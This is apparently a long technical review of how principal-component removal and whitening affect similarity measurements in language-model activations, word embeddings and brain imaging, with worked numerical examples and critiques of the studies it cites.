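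The d/100 rule is an even weaker guide to hidden layers. It comes from word vectors, mostly of width 300, and the number of unwanted directions need not grow with width. If word frequency occupies two directions at width 300, it need not occupy 27 at width 4,096. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test at width 768, removing seven components generally helped, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human ratings.

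### How to choose D

The first step is to find out what each component encodes. Input i has the score cᵢ·pⱼ on component j, and the analyst can correlate these scores with known properties such as text length, token position and word frequency. For categories such as language or topic, the analyst can instead compute the share of the variance in scores that is explained by differences between group averages. Reading the inputs with the highest and lowest scores can reveal properties that the analyst hadn't thought to test.

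The second step is to plot the study's result against D, starting at D = 0. Suppose eight texts cover every combination of two lengths, two topics and two tones. Their centered activations have the values ±3 for length, ±2 for topic and ±1 for tone, so the three components have variances of 9, 4 and 1.

| D | Removed | Average cosine, same topic | Average cosine, different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
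| 0 | Nothing | 0.05 | −0.29 |
| 1 | Length | 0.73 | −0.80 |
| 2 | Length and topic | −0.33 | 0.00 |

At D = 1, texts on the same topic are far more similar than texts on different topics, but at D = 2 the order reverses. An analyst could support either conclusion by reporting only one value of D. The plot and the component scores together show that the order reverses because the second component, which is removed at D = 2, represents topic.

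If a conclusion holds at one value of D but not at nearby values, and nothing explains the difference, it is probably an artifact of the chosen D. Removing D random directions, as Parupudi did, is a useful control.

The component spectrum can rule out some values of D. If components 7 and 8 have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample can mix them or reverse their order, so removing seven components deletes a somewhat arbitrary direction. Cutting at a clear drop in variance avoids this. Recomputing the components on random halves of the reference data also helps check that the result stays the same.

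Choosing the D with the best score and then reporting that score exaggerates the benefit of removing components. In a text-classification test, Mu and Viswanath tried values of D from 0 to 4 and reported the best result. The processed vectors did better in 34 of 40 comparisons, but each comparison set the best of several processed scores against a single raw score. Selecting D on separate data avoids this bias.

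### High variance without language information

The components with the most variance can be irrelevant to the question under study. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 language models from five families, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. In ten of the models, two components held at least 98% of the variance at the layer they analyzed, although the models' widths ranged from 1,024 to 5,120. The ten were all five Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the four larger BLOOM models. The procedure allowed no fewer than two components, so one may be enough to reach 98% in some of these models.

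Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize the language from different parts of the activations. In the middle layers of those ten models, classifiers that used the two leading components performed at about chance (10%), while those that used only the remaining components reached 96% to 99%. Removing the two leading components would therefore preserve nearly all the linearly readable information about language.

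Massive activations could explain this pattern, because a direction that separates a few extreme tokens from the rest carries little information about a token's language.

The OPT and XGLM models gave the opposite result. Classifiers that used the leading components did about as well as those that used the full activations, and classifiers that used the remaining components did poorly. However, the leading group in these models included hundreds or thousands of components, because it took that many to reach 98% of the variance. In OPT-6.7B, it took 3,477 of 4,096. The result therefore does not show that the first few components in these models encode language.

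Holmström and colleagues also compared four scores for how much a model shares its representations across languages. They fine-tuned each model on English examples, measured its performance on five tasks in other languages, and computed the rank correlation between this performance and each score.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation with performance in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | The languages among each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine, in the full space | 0.90 |
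| Average neuron correlation | Each unit's activations on translated sentences | 0.84 |
| Mixture-model dominance | How often a token fits another language better than its own, using only the leading components | 0.52 |
| Linear CKA | The similarities among the same sentences in two languages | 0.14 |

ILO was the only score with a statistically significant correlation when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family. This evidence is limited because there are five families, one of which has a single model. ILO also resembles the outcome it predicts, since both depend on how closely the languages mix.

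Mixture-model dominance fails because it selects components by their variance. In the ten models with two leading components, it measures language grouping in a plane that contains almost no language information. It also gives XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B the same score, 0.03, although XGLM-4.5B performs much better in other languages (0.55 against 0.41). The common practice of keeping enough components for 98% of the variance can therefore discard the information a study is meant to measure.

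ILO worked without removing the top components, even when two of them dominated the variance, so removal is not always necessary. If most tokens have similar values on those components, the other components determine which tokens are nearest. Subtracting the mean over all tokens and languages changed the peak ILO by at most 0.010. When Holmström and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each sentence before centering, centering changed the peak ILO by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models. This is consistent with the idea that averaging spreads the values of a few extreme tokens into every sentence vector.

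A plausible reason for CKA's weak result is that high-variance directions dominate the measure. Holmström and colleagues attribute the result partly to the offset that all activations share, but linear CKA removes this offset by subtracting the mean, so it cannot be the reason. None of the four scores used activations with the top components removed, so it is unknown whether removal would have improved CKA.

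### When the leading components carry the signal

For other questions, the leading components may contain most of the relevant information. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed toxic and safe online comments in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model and reports that the first 28 components contained 90% of the power to separate the two groups. The model has width 4,096, so the d/100 rule would remove 41 components. If the 28 components have close counterparts among those 41, removing the 41 would erase most of the distinction between toxic and safe text.

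This evidence is weaker than it appears. Mohanty and colleagues computed principal components separately for toxic and safe comments, then measured how much the difference between an activation's projections onto the jth component of each group varies. That difference tends to vary most for the leading components because the activations themselves vary most there, even if both groups have the same average. The measure can therefore be large without any separation between the groups.

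The 90% separation figure may also be a share of only the components that Mohanty and colleagues computed, rather than of all 4,096. They report that 50 components explain 47% of the variance in toxic comments, but elsewhere that 50 components contain about 90% of the same group's spectral energy. The second figure is probably a share of only the computed components. They did not test removing components. A direct test would compute the components over both groups together, remove them one at a time and measure how well a classifier still separates toxic from safe comments.

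In the same analysis, the median angle between the plane formed by the first two components of the safe comments and the corresponding plane for the toxic comments was about 58 degrees. Removing components computed only from safe reference data could therefore leave much of the dominant variation among toxic comments in place.

The direct measurements of performance described earlier are stronger evidence that removal can erase signal. They cover the GPT-2 models that Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned and Parupudi's encoders without a dominant dimension.

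An analyst therefore cannot tell from variance alone whether a component is a nuisance or a signal. The decision to remove it has to depend on what it encodes and on the research question, and the removed components need not be the first D. In the eight-text example, a researcher studying topic could remove the first and third components, which encode length and tone, and keep the second, which encodes topic. Any two texts would then have a cosine of 1 if they share a topic and −1 if they do not.

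## Whitening: which covariance to use and what it gains

Whitening keeps every direction, unlike top-component removal, which deletes those with the most variance. It rescales each direction to a variance of 1, so none can dominate a similarity score through its scale. However, directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise, then count as much as any other. The result depends on which variation the covariance matrix describes and how well the analyst can estimate it.

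### From principal components to Mahalanobis distance

The covariance matrix factors as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components p₁, …, p_d and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances λ₁, …, λ_d. The analyst whitens a centered activation vector c = x − μ in the following steps.

1. Compute Uᵀc, which lists the scores of c on the principal components. The covariance matrix of these scores is UᵀΣU = Λ, so they are uncorrelated and score j has variance λⱼ.
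2. Divide score j by √λⱼ, so that every score has variance 1. The result, Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀc, is PCA whitening.
3. For ZCA whitening, multiply the result by U, which rotates it back toward the original coordinates.

Step 3 is a rotation, so PCA and ZCA whitening give the same distances and cosines. After either one, the squared distance between two activation vectors u and v is

(u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v) = ∑ⱼ ((u − v)·pⱼ)² / λⱼ.

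Its square root is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures the difference along each component in standard deviations. In the four-point example, A1 and A2 differ by 6 along the tone axis, where the standard deviation is 3. A1 and B1 differ by 2 along the topic axis, where the standard deviation is 1. Both Mahalanobis distances are therefore 2.

### Limiting the amplification of low-variance directions

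*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) whitened last-layer activations of GPT-2-small and kept 256 of the 768 components. Before whitening, the first 16 components held 98.0% of the variance and the other 240 held 1.7%. Whitening gives all 256 equal variance, so the first 16 then hold 6% and the other 240 hold 94%.

Low-variance directions can contain signal. In Korun's data, components 513 to 768 held less than 0.1% of the variance, yet a score computed from them separated two types of prompts in 18 of 20 runs. However, this test used only 15 prompts per type. Another difference Korun found with the same prompts was significant in 90% of runs, but in only 5% after Korun doubled the number of prompts. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds had not revealed this weakness, because the prompts stayed the same.

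Small variances are also hard to estimate. If the data are Gaussian with d dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues estimated from n inputs range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For a width of 768 and 3,072 inputs, that is 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening new inputs with this estimate would give them a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.44 in another, although their variance was equal in every direction before whitening.

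Analysts limit the damage in three ways. *Truncation* whitens the first k components and drops the rest. *Shrinkage* pulls every eigenvalue toward the average eigenvalue λ̄ before dividing. *Partial whitening* brings the variances closer together without making them equal. The table shows the result of applying each method to the four points with the added noise coordinate, whose standard deviation is 0.001.

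| Treatment | Factor applied to a component with variance λ | Cosine A1–A2 (same topic) | Cosine A1–B1 (same tone) | Cosine A1–B2 (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| Full whitening | 1/√λ | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Truncation, k = 2 | 1/√λ for the first k, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 1/√((1 − α)λ + αλ̄) | −0.14 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
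| Partial whitening, p = 0.5 | λ^(−p/2) | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

Full whitening makes all pairs equally similar because it gives noise as much weight as tone and topic. The other treatments keep the noise small but differ in how much tone affects similarity.

Many studies add a fixed constant to every eigenvalue instead of a share of the average eigenvalue. This is also a form of shrinkage, but the constant has to fit the scale of the activations, as it does in standardization. Formulas such as Ledoit and Wolf's avoid this problem by estimating α from the data.

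The best k for truncation varies by task. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens Llama-2-7B vectors to select training examples for language models. Of the seven values of k tested, from 128 to 4,096, the best was 768, or 19% of the model's width. This is only one encoder and one task, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Is the scale of activations arbitrary?

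The main theoretical argument for whitening rests on Cain's substitution, described earlier, which multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix D and compensates in the next weights. It changes raw cosines but not Mahalanobis distance. The new covariance matrix is DΣDᵀ, and

(Du − Dv)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Du − Dv) = (u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v).

Cain also varied the strength of the substitution in the photograph classifier, measured by κ, the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. At κ = 1, D is a rotation, and nothing changed. At κ = 20, cosines shifted by 0.08 on average and 37% of the inputs had a different nearest neighbor, while the predictions stayed the same. Whitening can distort the original geometry even more. In Cain's digit classifier, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest.

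Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale even if the finished network's output is not. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Suppose we train such a model on the four centered points, with a step size of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1λ, which is 0.1 along tone and 0.9 along topic. After ten steps, the error along tone is almost zero, while 35% of the error along topic remains. If training stops early, the model has learned much more from tone than from topic. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) argues that whitening a network's training data can therefore reduce or even prevent generalization, although it typically speeds up learning.

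Kornblith and colleagues add that if a score ignored scale, two networks sharing only their large components would score the same as two sharing only their small ones.

Cain's argument shows that the output alone does not determine the scale of the activations. But it applies to fewer matrices D than the algebra suggests, because the network also has to produce Dh. If h comes from a layer with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, the preceding weights can generally absorb D only if it reorders units or multiplies each one by a positive number. Any other D needs an extra matrix in the network.

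In many transformers, this freedom nearly disappears. Layers add their outputs to a shared activation vector x, which RMSNorm rescales before the next sublayer uses it. Replacing x with Dx preserves this computation for all vectors only if D changes every length by the same factor. D must then be a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Cain tested a single layer in small models and acknowledges that normalization and residual pathways may limit the choice of D.

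The reply from Kornblith and colleagues is weaker for comparisons between inputs. A large component can recur in every training run because every network learns word frequency, but that component would still be a nuisance in a study of meaning.

Whitening has no uniquely correct set of coordinates, because the covariance matrix depends on the reference data. A sample of code and a sample of prose give different whitened distances in the same network. Truncation and shrinkage also lose the invariance that motivated whitening, because they use the original variances to decide which directions to suppress.

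### Total or within-group covariance

The covariance so far has been the *total covariance*, which covers all variation among the inputs, including the differences the study is about. Suppose two equally large groups have means at m and −m along one direction and a standard deviation of s within each group. The total variance is s² + m², so whitening places the two means

2m / √(s² + m²)

apart. This is always less than 2, no matter how well separated the groups are. With s = 1, the whitened distance is 1.9 for m = 3 and just under 2 for m = 30.

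*Within-group covariance* avoids this limit. The analyst subtracts each group's own mean before estimating the covariance, so the variance in the example is s² and the distance between the whitened means is 2m/s. With s = 1, that distance is 6 for m = 3 and 60 for m = 30. However, the analyst has to specify the groups in advance and treat all variation inside them as a nuisance.

The choice of covariance matters less for some linear classifiers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) separates true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models with the score θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where θ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and Σ is the covariance. This score equals the dot product of θ and x after both are multiplied by Σ^(−1/2). For two groups, total and within-group covariance give vectors Σ⁻¹θ that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The two scores therefore rank statements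 identically, even though the distance between the groups after whitening can differ greatly.

### Noise normalization in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers can also whiten with the noise covariance, which they can estimate by measuring the response to the same stimulus many times. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) treats each measured pattern as the true pattern plus noise, where the noise includes measurement error and real variation between trials. If the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, distances between the true patterns reflect how well a linear decoder could tell the conditions apart. Whitening with the noise covariance aims to make the noise equal in all directions.

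*Multivariate noise normalization* whitens response estimates using the noise covariance between voxels. Researchers fit a regression model to each voxel's time series, which gives a response estimate for each condition and a residual for each scan. If R is the matrix of residuals from one run, with a row for each of S scans, the noise covariance is estimated as RᵀR/S. They shrink this matrix and multiply the response estimates by its inverse square root. The *univariate* version divides each voxel by its own noise standard deviation and ignores correlations between voxels.

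Noise normalization alone leaves a bias, because noise adds to every squared distance. If two conditions have identical true patterns over 100 voxels with a noise variance of 1, their squared distance averages 200 instead of 0. Cross-validation removes this bias by multiplying differences from separate runs, A and B:

d² = (bᵢ − bⱼ)_A Σ⁻¹ (bᵢ − bⱼ)ᵀ_B,

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the response estimates for two conditions, written as rows. The noise in the two runs is independent, so it cancels on average, and estimates for identical patterns scatter around zero. This is the *cross-validated Mahalanobis distance*.

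Walther and colleagues recommended both steps in 2016. In simulations and in four fMRI datasets covering motor, sensory and high-level visual regions, noise normalization made individual participants' dissimilarity tables more reliable, regardless of the dissimilarity measure.

In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization on the reliability of neural dissimilarity*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on three other datasets using four measures: correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and cross-validated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. Their Mahalanobis distance estimates its covariance from repeated response estimates of the two conditions, so it already corrects for correlated variation. For each measure, they correlated the tables from odd and even runs, compared tables between participants, and compared them with a model of the expected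 similarities.

| Stimuli and brain region | Participants / conditions / runs | Reliability within participants | Reliability between participants | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings, primary visual cortex | 10 / 16 / 12 | Higher for all four measures | Higher for three | Higher for two |
| Objects, lateral occipitotemporal cortex | 14 / 54 / 16 | Higher for two | Higher for three | Higher for two |
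| Videos of touch, temporoparietal junction | 21 / 75 / 6 | Lower overall; significant for one measure alone | Lower for all four | Lower for all four |

The small number of runs does not explain the poor results for the touch videos. When Ritchie and colleagues used only six runs of the grating data, the two cross-validated distances still improved substantially. Nor does the number of scans explain them, since each run had 239 scans in the touch study and only 94 in the grating study. Results were also mixed in other brain regions. In early visual cortex in the object study, only Euclidean distance became significantly more reliable within participants.

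Univariate normalization had smaller effects in both directions. It improved all four measures for the gratings but did not significantly change any of them for the touch videos. The harm in the touch study therefore seems to come from correcting for correlations between voxels.

Noise normalization produced the largest gains for Euclidean distance, which initially had low reliability. Mahalanobis distance was already much more reliable without it. The case for noise normalization is strongest for distances that have no other correction for noise, but even these do not consistently benefit. Ritchie and colleagues recommend caution about adding steps to an analysis. Researchers who want to use noise normalization can check whether it improves reliability between odd and even runs.

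### What replaces noise in a deterministic network

A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, apart from small rounding differences, so there is no measurement noise from which to estimate a covariance. An analyst can instead use variation that should not matter to the study, such as differences among paraphrases of one sentence, photographs of one object or contexts of one word. This is within-group covariance, with each sentence, object or word as its own group.

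Simulations in Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, show when such a substitute works. Lin studied language models that score clinical interviews against the items of psychiatric questionnaires. Items with similar wording get similar scores whatever the speaker says, so correlations between item scores can reflect the wording rather than the patients' symptoms. To correct for this, Lin whitened the covariance C of the item scores with a reference matrix M:

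M^(−1/2) C M^(−1/2).

One choice for M was the similarity of the item texts. The other was the covariance of the scores within each speaker's interview, on the assumption that this variation is only a nuisance. In the simulations below, differences between speakers contained no symptom signal, so every positive result was a false positive. A well-calibrated test would produce a false positive about 5% of the time.

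| Variation within each speaker | False positives with the within-speaker reference |
|---|---|
| Same shape as the nuisance variation between speakers | 4.5% |
| Different directions from the nuisance variation between speakers | 86.5% |
| Contains real changes in symptoms | 97.5% |

The item-text reference gave 12.0% in the first case and between 7.0% and 12.0% overall, which was somewhat too permissive, but it never failed as badly. When Lin added a real difference between speakers, within-speaker changes in symptoms reversed the sign of the within-speaker reference. Its average partial correlation with the true structure was −0.11, compared with 0.27 for the item-text reference.

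The same two conditions apply to paraphrases. Their variation must resemble the nuisance variation between different sentences, and it must not include the distinction under study. If the paraphrases differ in tone, whitening by their covariance shrinks the differences in tone, which helps a study of topic but removes signal from a study of tone.

### Similarity between words and sentences

Most tests on text embeddings have used total covariance. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) whitened sentence vectors from four language models and computed the rank correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings on seven datasets. Each vector was an average over all tokens in the first and last layers.

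| Model (scores × 100) | Average of seven datasets, raw | Average, whitened | SICK dataset, raw | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

Su and colleagues had released a study of the same idea a week earlier. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, later reproduced the improvement for BERT. Huang and colleagues call the gains consistent, but scores on SICK fell for all four models. LaBSE, a model trained to place translations close together, gained almost nothing on average.

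*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) found the largest gains from whitening for GPT-2. Its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on one set of word pairs, from 0.097 to 0.411 on another, and from 0.428 to 0.596 on the sentence pairs of the STS Benchmark. But two encoders trained to spread out their sentence vectors lost accuracy on the same sentence pairs, falling from 0.840 to 0.786 and from 0.845 to 0.811. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA but generally not for models fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

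Whitening raised BERT's STS Benchmark score from 0.591 to 0.687 in Huang and colleagues' test but lowered it from 0.633 to 0.578 in Ono and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues computed the covariance from the sentences they whitened, while Ono and colleagues used 100,000 samples from Wikipedia. The studies also used different layers, so the cause is uncertain.

Neither comparison includes centering alone, so some of the improvement, perhaps much of it in GPT-2, may come from subtracting the mean. Whitening is worth testing on general language models, but these results give little reason to apply it to encoders already trained for similarity.

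### Losses in classification

Forooghi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on raw and whitened sentence vectors from eight models, using seven datasets. They averaged the results over five versions of whitening.

| Encoder | Width | Average accuracy, raw → whitened | Product reviews (3,777 samples) | Film reviews (10,664 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% → 76.3% | 86.2% → 82.2% | 81.0% → 78.8% |
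| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% → 77.3% | 93.1% → 83.3% | 88.9% → 84.0% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% → 66.2% | 90.4% → 60.8% | 87.1% → 75.9% |

They report a loss for every model on every dataset, but their results include one gain, of 0.14 points for a fine-tuned BERT model. The other 55 comparisons are all losses.

Full whitening with a well-estimated covariance is invertible, so every linear boundary between raw vectors has an exact counterpart between whitened ones. Whitening therefore keeps the information that a linear classifier needs, and the loss must arise when the classifier learns from limited data. Whitening enlarges low-variance directions, which lets the classifier fit the training labels using differences that do not generalize to new sentences. The larger losses at greater widths support this explanation.

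The product reviews are an extreme case because LLaMA's width exceeds the number of samples. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and whitening within the sample's span makes all inputs equally far apart, consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' theorem. These results are a good reason not to whiten wide activations before training a classifier on a few thousand examples. They are less informative about whitening with a well-estimated, shrunken covariance.

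### Bias tests before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues applied whitening to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers use to look for social biases in embeddings. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words P and unpleasant words N, the test computes

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with P) − (mean cosine of w with N).

It then compares two groups of target words, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' mean s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all target words.

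Across seven models and ten tests, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases. Twelve associations lost significance and ten gained it. Eight of the twelve losses were in tests comparing European-American with African-American names. In GPT-2, the association of musical instruments with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness changed from −0.87 to 1.05.

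Ono and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the raw measurements were distorted. The GPT-2 result supports this interpretation, because people reliably associate instruments with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness. But in one encoder trained to spread out its vectors, the same association fell from 1.47 to 0.15 after whitening. By the same reasoning, whitening erased a real association. A change in significance therefore does not show which measurement is right, and an audit that reports only whitened results could miss a bias.

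The reference data also differ from the test data. For the transformer models, Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance from sentences but applied it to word vectors averaged over up to 20 contexts, which may not vary in the same directions. They prefer ZCA whitening because it keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals. This choice cannot have affected the results, because WEAT uses only cosines, and PCA whitening gives the same cosines.

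## When whitening makes unrelated things look orthogonal

Whitening a small number of inputs can make all of them equally dissimilar, as happened with the LLaMA vectors for product reviews. With more inputs, the dissimilarities are less uniform, but whitening still determines the size of a typical cosine. Some researchers have nevertheless presented near-zero cosines in whitened spaces as evidence of how language models organize concepts.

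### Few inputs end up equally far apart

A linear map can stretch any triangle into an equilateral one, and full whitening does this to any three points that do not lie on one line. For example, (0, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart, and both are about 100 from (100, 0). After whitening, all three distances are √6, or about 2.45, so the two points that were close together are now as far from each other as from the third.

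The same happens to n inputs whenever n is at most d + 1 and the centered activation matrix Xc has its maximum rank, n − 1.

1. Write Xc = ASBᵀ, its singular value decomposition. A has n rows, B has d rows, both have n − 1 orthonormal columns, and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers.
2. The covariance matrix is BS²Bᵀ/n, so the standard deviations along the columns of B are the entries of S/√n. Dividing by them gives the whitened matrix Z = √n ABᵀ. The matrix S, which held the spread of the data, has canceled.
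3. The dot products between inputs are ZZᵀ = nAAᵀ. Because the centered rows sum to zero, the n − 1 columns of A are all orthogonal to the vector of ones, and together they span everything orthogonal to it. Therefore AAᵀ = I − 11ᵀ/n, and ZZᵀ = nI − 11ᵀ.

Every whitened vector has squared length n − 1, and every pair has a dot product of −1. All pairs therefore have a cosine of −1/(n − 1) and a squared distance of 2n, whatever the data. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the covariance, which makes the squared distance 2(n − 1). Either way, all distances are equal, so the nearest neighbors depend only on rounding errors. This is why full whitening made the four points with the added noise coordinate all equally similar.

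Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues shows that a similarity score unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between activation matrices whose rank equals the number of inputs. Take two such matrices X and Y for the same n inputs, both of width p. Add p − n linearly independent rows to each, orthogonal to its existing rows, to get two invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. The score must therefore give the same value whether X or Y is compared with a third matrix. Cosine after full whitening is unchanged by such maps, so the result applies to it. Centered data have rank at most n − 1, and the same proof covers them with n − 1 in place of n.

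Adding a small constant ε to every variance before whitening does not prevent the collapse. A component with variance λ then ends up with variance λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 unless ε is comparable to λ or larger. This shrinkage helps only when ε is large enough to preserve some of the original differences in variance.

### Many inputs have a fixed typical cosine

With more than d + 1 inputs, whitened cosines can differ from pair to pair, but their typical size is still nearly fixed. The reason is a link between cosines and the participation ratio, PR. For centered vectors c₁, …, cₙ, the squared dot products over all n² ordered pairs add up to

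Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ·cⱼ)² = ‖XcXcᵀ‖² = ‖XcᵀXc‖² = n² Σλₖ²,

where λₖ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If all the vectors are equally long, their squared length is Σλₖ. Dividing by its square gives

mean squared cosine = Σλₖ² / (Σλₖ)² = 1/PR.

The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√PR. This average includes each input's cosine of 1 with itself, which hardly matters when n is much larger than PR. Without those terms, the mean squared cosine is (n/PR − 1)/(n − 1). For the four centered points, where PR is 1.22, this gives 0.76, which matches the mean square of their six pairwise cosines, each ±0.8 or −1.

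Full whitening sets PR to d and therefore the typical cosine to about 1/√d. The table applies the formula to width 2,048.

| Number of inputs | Typical size of a cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0017 |
| 2,049 | 0.0005 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 |
| 20,480 | 0.021 |
| 256,000 | 0.022 |

Whitening can lower cosines a lot. Parupudi's participation ratio for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to about 7 directions out of 3,584. Centered vectors with that spectrum and similar lengths have a typical cosine near 0.4. Whitening reduces this to 0.017, even if the vectors represent nothing.

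Real whitened vectors vary in length. For 5,000 points from a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.65 for the whitened lengths. The average length is close to √768, or 27.7, so the lengths vary by only about 2%. Embeddings may vary more, but weighting each squared cosine by the product of the two squared lengths corrects for this and makes the average exactly 1/d for any dataset whitened with its own covariance.

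An average near 1/√d is therefore uninformative about the model. Any information in whitened cosines has to come from which pairs depart from that average and by how much. At width 2,048, up to 0.2% of pairs can have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 without violating the rule. That is up to about 500 such partners per token in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

### The causal inner product

A dispute about language models depends on this distinction. It began when Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) asked, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, which dot product suits the vectors for output words. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation vector for the text x and γ(y) is that token's output vector. Cain's argument about arbitrary scale applies here too, because replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ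 leaves every probability unchanged.

Park and colleagues chose a dot product based on how concepts relate in meaning. They define a *causal inner product* as one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if a word can take any combination of their values. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French is not separable from a change from English to Russian.

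To compute this inner product, Park and colleagues assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man. This assumption narrows the choice of inner product but leaves d numbers free, one scale for each of d separable concepts. The researchers say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1. The result is γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, which equals the ordinary dot product after whitening with the covariance of the output vectors.

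"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" measures directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, such as male to female or verb to past tense, taking each direction as the average difference between paired words. After whitening, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Unrelated directions in a whitened space of width 4,096 have a typical cosine of 0.016, so random lists of word pairs would also look nearly orthogonal.

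The departures from zero are more informative because whitening does not force them. Verb concepts were similar to one another, as were language pairs, and capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar capitalization rules. Whitening also does not force a concept's word pairs to share a direction, but for 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between two paired words aligned with the direction estimated from the concept's other pairs far more than differences between random words did.

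The steering experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. Adding the whitened male-to-female direction to λ(x) raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king". The log odds of two tokens are the dot product of λ(x) with the difference between their output vectors, so steering changes them by the causal inner product of the male-to-female direction with that difference, multiplied by the steering strength. A near-zero change therefore means only that the direction and the difference are nearly orthogonal under this inner product.

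### Animals, emotions and nonsense categories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They predicted that a parent concept, such as "animal", is orthogonal to the difference between a child and the parent, such as "mammal" minus "animal". They also predicted that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron. They reported both patterns in Gemma-2B, a model of width 2,048, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy.

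In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that these patterns are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the published code on a list of emotions and on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words. The plots for joy and sadness and for the nonsense categories showed the same right angles as those for animals. The nonsense categories also formed simplices. Replacing Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones gave the same patterns.

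Their proof contains an error. Whitening turns the covariance matrix into the identity, and from this they conclude that the whitened vectors are orthogonal to one another. But the covariance matrix describes products between dimensions, averaged over inputs, while their claim is about products between inputs. In the whitened four-point example, the two dimensions are uncorrelated, yet A1 and B2 have a cosine of −1. If the vocabulary size n is no larger than the number of dimensions, every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is close to the claimed zero. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so only the typical cosine of 0.022 applies.

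Near-orthogonal words do not by themselves produce the hierarchical pattern. If the child vector c is orthogonal to the parent vector p, then p·(c − p) = −‖p‖², which is not zero. The pattern requires c·p = p·p. A nonsense hierarchy can meet this condition because the child's words are also among the parent's words. Suppose m unrelated words have whitened vectors that are orthogonal to each other with squared length r², and let p be their average. The average c of any k of these words satisfies

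c·p = k r²/(km) = r²/m = p·p.

The child vector minus the parent vector is then exactly orthogonal to the parent vector, whichever words the analyst puts in the categories. Vectors in the whitened vocabulary are only nearly orthogonal, so for them the result is approximate.

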